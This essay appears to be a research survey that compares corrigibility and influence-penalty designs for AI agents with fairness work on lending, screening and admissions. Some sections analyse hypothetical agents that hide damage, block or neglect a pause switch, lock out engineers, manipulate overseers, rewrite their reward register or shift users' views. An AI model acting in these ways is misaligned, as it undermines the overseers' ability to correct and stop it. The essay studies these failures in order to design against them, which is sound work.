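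We can apply the same test to an operator's beliefs, although Armstrong and colleagues use it for reward functions. Suppose the robot causes damage in 10 percent of shifts and the operator trusts its reports. If the reports are honest, the operator believes there was damage in 10 percent of shifts, so the average belief does not change from what it was before the reports. If the robot always reports "no damage", the average falls to zero. Requiring a constant average therefore allows honest reports and rules out this lie.

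This requirement doesn't rule out every lie. A robot that hid the damage in ten shifts and invented damage in ten others would leave the average unchanged. A robot that reported nothing would also leave it unchanged, so the designer still needs a separate requirement to inform.

### A switch the agent has no reason to repair

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, requires an agent to accept being shut down, not manipulate its programmers, and repair its safety mechanisms or at least report when they break. One design the paper examines, utility indifference, gives the agent the same reward for being stopped as for continuing. If the warehouse robot earns 10 points for an hour's work, it also earns 10 points for an hour spent paused, so it gains nothing by blocking the pause signal.

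But the robot also gains nothing from a working receiver. If the receiver breaks and repairing it would take working time worth 0.1 points, the robot leaves it broken. It would also take the receiver apart if the parts were worth 0.1 points to its work. When an agent's return doesn't depend on a variable, the agent never gains by giving up return solely to benefit that variable. An agent therefore can't both have no incentive to influence the switch and have an incentive to maintain it, which is also a theorem, though a narrow one.

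The designer can avoid the contradiction by separating two variables, whether the operator presses the switch and whether its receiver works. The robot could be indifferent to presses but earn an extra point for a working receiver, which would make a repair worthwhile even if it loses 0.1 points. However, the designer then has to measure the condition of the receiver, and of every other safeguard, in a way the robot can't fake. The robot might also resist an engineer who wanted to replace the receiver with a better one.

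Another answer is to make the agent unsure of its goal. Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. Carrying it out has an expected value of −2, so without a working pause switch the robot should drop the plan and get 0. If the operator will stop bad plans and allow good ones, a working switch raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot would therefore give up as many as 6 points to repair the switch, but none if it became certain that the plan was good.

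*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) centers on the difference between an agent that is uncertain of its goal and one that treats its goal as settled. An uncertain agent prefers to defer to people, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and people use their override rationally. If an agent treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people, the chance of an override reduces how fully it can expect to achieve almost any goal. The exceptions are goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the override.

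Even a goal of human welfare may not protect overseers from manipulation, because an agent can make an override less likely without harming anyone. Clark also considers an agent that would harm the overseers by taking control of them. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of a million people, and ten of them hold the override. Ruining the lives of all ten lowers the total by only 0.001 percent. In the simplest version of Clark's model, this loss deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would recover by controlling them. If it would recover 1 percent, at least 10,000 people would have to hold the override.

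This result assumes that the goal counts everyone's welfare equally, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. Clark notes that the argument does not cover a proposal by Elliott Thornley, because it deliberately gives the agent incomplete preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, such an agent neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good, so no single number represents how well it is doing.

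### Value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has doubted that a measure of an agent's impact can simultaneously be value-free (independent of what people care about), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan), and useful (still letting the agent do worthwhile work). Nobody seems to have proved in general that these three properties are incompatible.

Suppose an agent may take any action whose measured impact is below some limit. If some catastrophic action scores no higher than the lowest-scoring useful one, any limit that permits useful work also permits the catastrophe. For example, one short message might order more packing tape and another might order an attack. A measure that counted only the immediate physical changes would score them the same.

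A measure that also counted later effects could distinguish those messages without information about which result people prefer. Turner and colleagues' penalty with random auxiliary goals already does something like this in small gridworlds. Shah's doubt is about much larger environments, where a capable agent has many more plans to choose from and a value-free measure would have to score every catastrophic plan higher than some useful plan.

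## Influence compared with what, and over how long?

An influence penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make an agent interfere with what the penalty is meant to protect. The period the comparison covers also matters, because small effects can add up and some effects appear late. Fairness researchers have mostly studied this timing problem, since loans and recommendations change the people who receive them.

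### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state of the environment when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the state it would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state it would be in now if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only.

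They tested these in small gridworlds. One is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry person eats a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With that state as the baseline, agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, they left it alone, because the person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

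In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Many agents therefore collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions were mainly agents whose penalty counted only irreversible losses. They received no penalty for taking the vase off, so they had no reason to put it back. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, and no agent with that baseline put the vase back.

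### A switch that people want to change

The same problems can arise with a pause switch. Suppose a shift lasts 20 steps, and the warehouse robot loses 1 point for every step on which its pause receiver differs from the baseline. An engineer plans to install a better receiver at step 5. With the starting-state baseline, the robot would lose 16 points after the replacement, so it gains by locking the engineer out if it gives up less than 16 points of work to do so. With either inaction baseline, the engineer would have replaced the receiver anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

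Now suppose the receiver is broken at the start, and the robot earns 10 points for repairing it at step 1. The starting-state and inaction baselines both contain a broken receiver, so the robot would lose 20 points over the shift if it left the receiver working. It scores higher by repairing the receiver, collecting the 10 points and breaking it again one step later, for a total of 9. With the stepwise baseline, the robot loses 1 point for the repair and would lose another for breaking the receiver, so it leaves the receiver working.

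The stepwise baseline fails in a third case, where the robot disconnects a working receiver by accident. From the next step on, the baseline includes the disconnected receiver, so the robot would lose a point for reconnecting it but not for leaving it disconnected.

| Baseline | Engineer replaces the receiver | Robot's task is to repair the receiver | Robot disconnects the receiver by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
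| Starting state | Robot locks the engineer out | Robot repairs it, then breaks it again | Robot reconnects it |
| Inaction | Robot lets the engineer work | Robot repairs it, then breaks it again | Robot reconnects it |
| Stepwise inaction | Robot lets the engineer work | Robot repairs it and leaves it working | Robot leaves it disconnected |

An ordinary off-switch test would not reveal the problem with the engineer. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every agent with the starting-state baseline left its off switch alone, but nobody in that gridworld tried to alter the switch.

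### When doing nothing is unsafe

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a highway will probably crash if the agent does nothing. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. With the stepwise baseline, a crash can be the default outcome at every moment, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A designer can replace inaction with a policy that experts know is safe, but writing such a policy takes time and is not always possible.

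Lindner and colleagues also think that an agent should undo some of its effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise penalty that includes predicted effects counts the broken vase against the agent as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between effects that are only a means to the task, such as the open door, and effects that are the point of the task, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. An agent should undo the first kind and preserve the second, but none of the three baselines distinguishes between them.

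One proposed solution is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which its task remains complete. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. But it would also lose reward if someone switched it off after it finished, so it would have an incentive to prevent shutdown.

A further objection is that in some environments, tiny actions have large and unpredictable effects. An agent that crosses a room may change the weather weeks later. If the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, the agent will do nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may not stop it from causing serious harm. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Protecting a single variable reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the exact minute in which an operator presses a pause switch may depend on trivial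 details. Comparing the probability of a pause over a whole shift would be less sensitive to those details.

### Equal approval rates can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study what fairness constraints do to borrowers after one round of lending. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged. The average change in a group's score is

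Δμ = Σₓ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people the lender approves, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for borrowers who start at x.

A policy causes "active harm" if Δμ is negative, and "relative harm" if Δμ is lower than it would be if the lender only maximized profit. The baseline for active harm is the group's starting state, which in this model is also the result of making no loans. The baseline for relative harm is the result of a default policy.

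Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 67 percent. The lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at 80 percent. A lender that only maximizes profit therefore lends to people whose scores will rise on average, and causes no active harm. Liu and colleagues prove that maximizing profit causes no active harm whenever every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score.

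Equal approval rates can change the result. Suppose Group 1 has 900 people and Group 2 has 100. In Group 1, 80 percent of people have a 90 percent chance of repaying, but in Group 2 only 20 percent do. The table shows how Group 2's average score changes for two possible repayment chances among everyone else.

| Lender's rule | Approved in Group 2 | Change if the rest have a 50% chance | Change if the rest have a 75% chance |
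|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20 | +10.5 points | +10.5 points |
| Maximum profit with equal approval rates | 80 | −12 points | +21.8 points |

The lender approves 80 percent of both groups because turning away good borrowers in Group 1 would cost it more than the extra defaults in Group 2 do. In the 50 percent case, those defaults lower Group 2's average score. If Group 2 made up more than a quarter of the population, the lender would instead cut Group 1's approval rate to 20 percent, and Group 2 would gain the same 10.5 points as without the constraint.

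Liu and colleagues prove in general that demographic parity causes active harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and approving it at the other group's profit-maximizing rate would lower its average score. Equal opportunity can also cause harm, and neither criterion is better in every setting. Equal opportunity can make a lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, if the lender was already approving a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's. Replacing the constraint with a penalty leads to the same kinds of outcome, and the lender moves from maximum profit towards full parity as the penalty weight grows.

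Both criteria are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then approves too few people to begin with. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The results matched their theory under several assumptions about profits and score changes.

### When a fairer lender does better later

Moderate pressure towards fairness may help where full parity does harm. As the lender in the example lowers its cutoff for Group 2, it would first reach any applicants with a 67 to 80 percent chance of repaying, who benefit from a loan on average. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that the lender can benefit too. They choose cutoffs on today's data using different weights for fairness, then apply the same cutoffs to the population after one round of loans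 has changed people's scores.

In the main result, fairness means reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. Suppose applicants at the lender's break-even point end up, on average, less costly to the lender if approved than if refused. Then every fairness weight below some positive level is a mistake in hindsight, because a higher weight would have improved the lender's outcome or fairness without worsening either.

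The simulation used American credit scores for 500,000 applicants. A default lowered a score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. When repayment added 37.5 points, weights below about 0.09 were mistakes of this kind. When repayment added 150 points, that threshold rose to about 0.27. At a weight of about 0.27, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 550 instead of 655, while the cutoff for white applicants did not change.

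When fairness instead meant equalizing the two groups' rejection rates, the lender also raised its cutoff for white applicants, who made up 88 percent of the population. Under this definition, its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

A better result for the lender can also hide harm to borrowers. In one simulation, scores could change only by falling after a default. Lending to more Black applicants made the lender's later decisions more accurate, because those who defaulted became less likely to repay and the lender was more often right to refuse them. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn against treating a gain in accuracy as evidence that applicants are better off.

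### Fairness over many rounds

Deng and colleagues impose their fairness constraint in every round, but they acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem Liu and colleagues found. They attribute that problem to a mismatch between the institution's reward and people's well-being. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) includes delayed impact in the constraint. The designer defines one or more measures of delayed impact, g_j(θ), for a model with parameters θ, and training must keep each at or below zero.

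Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, limit the total instead. Their agent maximizes its reward over H steps subject to

E[disparity₁ + disparity₂ + … + disparity_H] ≤ limit

so it may accept more disparity now if that leads to less later. It doesn't know in advance how people will respond, and learns this while making real decisions. Under certain assumptions about those responses, they prove that one of their algorithms has an average shortfall in reward and an average excess of disparity that both shrink towards zero as it gains experience.

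They compared this approach with a classifier retrained at every step to minimize its current errors and its current violation of demographic parity, weighted equally. In a simulated population based on census data, the retrained classifier widened the gap between the two groups' qualification rates, and its violations of parity grew over time. The long-term agents raised qualification rates in both groups. In another simulation, approving many people earned a high reward at first but lowered qualification rates later, and the long-term agent learned to give up some of the early reward.

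Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate such a method without trying it on real people. Early unfairness could also be hard to justify to the people who experience it.

### The same decision every week

Counterfactual fairness can also apply to a series of decisions. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 12-week program to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, an agent assigns each patient a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counselor, based partly on the pain the patient reports. Hispanic patients may report less pain for cultural reasons, so the agent could underestimate their pain and give them fewer counselor calls.

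The constraint applies the counterfactual test every week, with the patient's past calls held fixed. To enforce it, Zhang and colleagues estimate what each patient would have reported as a member of every group. Suppose a Hispanic patient's first pain score is 4, the 60th percentile for Hispanic patients. If the 60th percentile for everyone else is 6, the method replaces the score with the pair (4, 6). A patient from the other group who reports a 6 gets the same pair, so the agent receives the same input for both patients. For later weeks, the method compares patients with similar histories.

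An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the adjusted data. The method assumes that a patient would hold the same rank in either group, which no data can confirm. With further assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove limits on the unfairness at each step and on the long-run loss of reward.

The constraint applies to the calls, though, not to the patients' health. If each call lowered pain by 0.2 points in one group and 0.1 in the other, equal treatment would create a gap of 1.2 points after 12 weeks. The agent could not close the gap by giving the second group more calls, because its decisions would then depend on group.

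### A recommender with less reason to change its users

Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on a simulated recommender system that changes its users. The simulation comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) and has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learn to pick articles that users will click on. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This favors networks whose users have become easier to predict.

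To remove that advantage, Farquhar and colleagues scored the networks with users' preferences set by each of their three baselines. The fixed state was users' initial preferences, and the policy baseline was random recommendations. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, without noticeably reducing accuracy. User loyalty, which the designers did not mind the system influencing, changed about as much as before.

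But preferences still drifted, as they did even with a recommender that picked articles at random. An accurate recommender causes more drift, since it shows people the same topics more often. The random recommender's effect counts as influence if the baseline is users' initial preferences, but not if the baseline is the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called context swapping, which moves each network to a different population of users at every step. A network then doesn't benefit directly from the changes it has just caused, although it returns to the same users after a fixed number of steps. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, swapping slowed learning at first, so users' preferences drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift.

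### Daily limits and total limits

In both fields, then, an agent can satisfy a constraint at every step and still produce a bad result in the long run. Suppose the warehouse operator presses the pause switch in 80 percent of hazards, but working with the robot makes the operator slightly less attentive. The designer allows the robot to lower the chance of a press by at most 0.5 percent of the previous day's value. If the robot lowers it by the full 0.5 percent every day, it never breaks the limit, but after 200 days the operator presses the switch in only 29 percent of hazards.

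Comparing the operator's current state with their state on the first day would show the decline, but it would also attribute to the robot changes that had other causes, such as a new shift schedule. A similar warehouse with the same schedule and no robot would be a better comparison.

A limit on total influence, such as the one Yin and colleagues use, has a different weakness, because an agent could use its whole allowance in a short period. If a robot's limit for 200 days were equal to one day without a working pause switch, it could disable the switch for a full day and leave it alone on the other 199. Someone could be hurt on that day, so the designer would need to limit the robot's influence at each step as well as in total.

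## Is it better to forbid a dependence or to judge the consequences?

Judging the consequences works better when people agree on what would be an improvement and can measure it. Otherwise, forbidding the dependence is easier to defend. For an agent, it also matters whether the designer could enforce a reward for good consequences.

### Equal rates that make people worse off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that formal fairness criteria often harm the groups they are meant to protect. Their simplest example is diabetes screening. A blood test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5 percent, and there are enough tests for everyone. A larger share of Asian Americans than of White Americans meets that cutoff, so applying it to everyone violates demographic parity. To screen equal shares, doctors would need a different cutoff for each group.

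| | Screened with a 1.5% cutoff | Cutoff needed for parity | Screened under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans | 81% | 2.2% | 75% |
| White Americans | 69% | 1.0% | 75% |

Under parity, some Asian Americans miss a diabetes test they should have and some White Americans take one they don't need, with no benefit to anyone in return. Hiding race from the risk model doesn't help either. Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index, so a 1.5 percent cutoff on a race-blind model works like a cutoff of about 3 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for White patients.

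When a program has limited places, a constraint can also take places away from a disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data that closely imitate one hospital's records to study a program that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. The program had about 1,000 places for roughly 50,000 patients, and a model predicted who would have high medical costs.

| Rule | Enrolled patients who had high costs | Enrolled Black patients |
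|---|---|---|
| Enroll those most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equalize false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients had high costs more often, and the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of those who did. Equalizing the share missed therefore meant raising the enrollment threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and the same constraint increased Black enrollment. So a hospital can't tell whether the constraint helps Black patients without looking at its consequences.

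But the hospital also has to choose the right consequences to judge. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were much more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would rather enroll the patients whose health would improve most.

### A lottery that nobody prefers

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove a more general result about causal fairness criteria. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder prefers another policy that stays within the same limit on places.

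Suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. It knows only each applicant's group and whether their test score is high or low. High scorers have a 90 percent chance of graduating if admitted, and low scorers 50 percent. Sixty applicants in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2 have high scores. Everyone on the admissions committee wants more graduates. Some members also want more students from Group 2, and they disagree about how much that matters.

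The college decides to require counterfactual fairness. Suppose that any applicant might have had either score had they belonged to the other group. Let p be the highest chance of admission the college gives any type of applicant, and suppose high scorers in Group 1 have it. Their chance must equal the average chance they would have had in Group 2, where some would have scored high and others low. Since no type has a chance above p, that average can equal p only if both types in Group 2 have a chance of exactly p. The same rule then gives low scorers in Group 1 a chance of p as well, so the college has to admit applicants by a lottery in which everyone has the same chance.

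| Policy | Admitted from Group 1 | Admitted from Group 2 | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 | 25 | 34 |
| 20 high scorers from Group 1 and all 30 from Group 2 | 20 | 30 | 45 |

Every member of the committee prefers the policy in the last row, however much they care about diversity. The argument for a lottery fails if group membership changes every score by the same fixed amount, because the college could then subtract that amount. The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example does this by removing the effect of race on drivers' preference for red cars.

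### What "almost always" means

The general theorem covers counterfactual fairness, its path-specific versions and two other causal criteria. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and separately among those who would not. Ordinary equalized odds has the same problem.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the stakeholders must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about how much weight to give to group. Second, the value of applicants must vary continuously, so that no large set of them is tied. (The college example has ties, but a separate theorem covers the lottery.)

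Under these assumptions, the fair policies are strongly dominated for almost every population, meaning that a population chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. If there are finitely many types of people, the shares of each type in a population are the coordinates of a point in space. The exceptions to the theorem take up no volume in that space, just as a line drawn on a square takes up no area. Nilforoshan and colleagues use an extension of this idea that covers infinitely many types.

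The reason is that the college has fewer cutoffs to choose than conditions to meet. A policy that isn't dominated admits everyone above some cutoff in each group, so with two groups there are two cutoffs. The limit on places and equal admission rates among future graduates together determine both, so rates among future dropouts would be equal only by coincidence. Demographic parity adds just one condition to the limit on places, so the theorem does not cover it, and a policy with equal admission rates across groups can sometimes avoid being dominated.

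The theorem concerns exact equality and doesn't show how large the loss is. It also leaves out people who value equal treatment for its own sake. A committee member who would tolerate fewer graduates to avoid using different cutoffs by race might still prefer the lottery.

### Fair statistics and bad outcomes

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Vendors of automated hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its tool's scores predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a candidate's video, one tool gave the video a much higher score. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still make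 all candidates perform for a machine that can't predict how well they would do the job.

People's responses to an algorithm matter too. Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Comparing the algorithm's error rates would not have revealed this.

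Narayanan would use fairness metrics as diagnostics for possible discrimination in a whole system, but never as constraints. He also thinks looking only for discrimination is too narrow. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still ask whether a court should detain someone for a crime they might commit later.

### When people can't agree on the consequences

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes between treating a fairness constraint as a principle and treating it as a rule of thumb for getting good outcomes, and it considers both defensible. Someone can accept the dominance theorem and still keep the constraint as a principle, but anyone who uses it as a rule of thumb needs a reason to expect better results from it than from judging the outcomes directly.

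One reason to forbid a dependence is that judging its consequences may be too hard. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) criticize common fairness definitions for neglecting consequences, but they concede that consequentialism may not offer a workable way to choose. Outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and someone has to add those values up. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper in which Charles Lindblom argues that officials can't state their values in advance and discover them only by choosing between specific policies. But an algorithm needs its objective in advance, and if nobody works one out carefully, the developers may pick whatever is technically convenient.

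Corbett-Davies and colleagues anticipate the idea that constraints could settle disputes about values. They reply that constraints often leave every side worse off, as in the college example. The reply is strong when the stakeholders agree on what counts as an improvement and disagree only about how much it matters. It is weaker when one side sees a benefit where another sees a harm, because few policies are then better for everyone.

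But a constraint also involves value judgments. In *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), a regulator doesn't know how much loans are worth to borrowers and requires equal opportunity. This criterion in effect measures a group's welfare by the share of its good borrowers who get loans. If that share is a poor measure of the group's welfare, the constraint can harm the disadvantaged group.

The remaining reason is that whoever judges the consequences may have a stake in the answer. A lender that assesses its own lending has a motive to conclude that its most profitable rule is also best for borrowers. An auditor can check approval rates or error rates without trusting the lender's account. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that formal criteria are easy to test automatically in many settings, while weighing consequences is hard and doesn't scale. But the hiring tools show that a company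 can meet a formal criterion and still avoid the more important assessment of consequences.

### What the dispute means for agents

The fairness papers do not apply this dispute to influence penalties, and the dominance theorem does not carry over directly. The college committee can pick a better policy because it knows what it wants. An agent without a ban maximizes a reward that may leave out something people want, so its higher return does not show that anyone would prefer its policy.

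A designer who could state and enforce the right value of every change to a user's beliefs or to the overseer would need no ban. They could put those values in the reward, and the agent would make the good changes and avoid the bad ones. The case for a ban depends on the designer being unable to do this, which is what Farquhar and colleagues mean by calling a state "subtle". In their recommender experiment, they could not score the system against an ideal reward because they did not know what users' preferences ought to be.

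An agent that judges the consequences of its own actions has a stake in the answer. If the warehouse robot may disable its pause switch whenever it predicts good consequences, its prediction matters most when pausing would reduce its reward.

### A reward register

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward is a number in a memory register that training reads every hour. The designer can easily state the right values, because the robot should never write to the register itself. Enforcing them is hard because a robot that can write any number into the register can cancel out any deduction or influence penalty. The designer has to put the register out of reach or remove the incentive, for instance by scoring predicted events with the current reward program.

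The ban needs to cover only changes to the register that bypass the work, because moving boxes is supposed to raise the number. Such changes would benefit hardly anyone. The main exception is correcting an error in the register, and the robot can report that to an engineer instead. The consequentialist objection therefore has little force here. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that a reward program may be easy enough to isolate that accidental damage is unlikely, in which case removing the incentive may be enough.

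### A user's political views

The objection has more force for political views, because many influences on them are good. Suppose a recommender can show 100 users an accurate article about what a ballot measure would cost, and 10 of them change their minds. A false article would change the same 10 minds. A measure of influence based only on users' opinions gives both articles the same score, so a strict ban would rule out both. Voters on both sides might prefer a recommender that shows accurate news to one that avoids anything persuasive. If they all did, the ban would be dominated in the same sense as the college's lottery.

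But designing for consequences is also harder here than for the register. The measure's supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the same change of mind was good or bad, and a company or government that chose between them would have a stake in the result. A designer can avoid much of this problem with a path-specific objective, which removes the incentive to change users' views but still lets the recommender show the accurate article to people who want to read it.

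This may not be enough, because the articles a user finds most interesting could also be the ones that would radicalize them, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Narayanan's advice about fairness metrics seems right for such cases. The designer can track how users' views change and have people investigate large shifts, without training the recommender to keep the shifts at zero. The designer can also forbid invented quotations directly, since people who disagree about the ballot measure may still agree that the recommender shouldn't show them.
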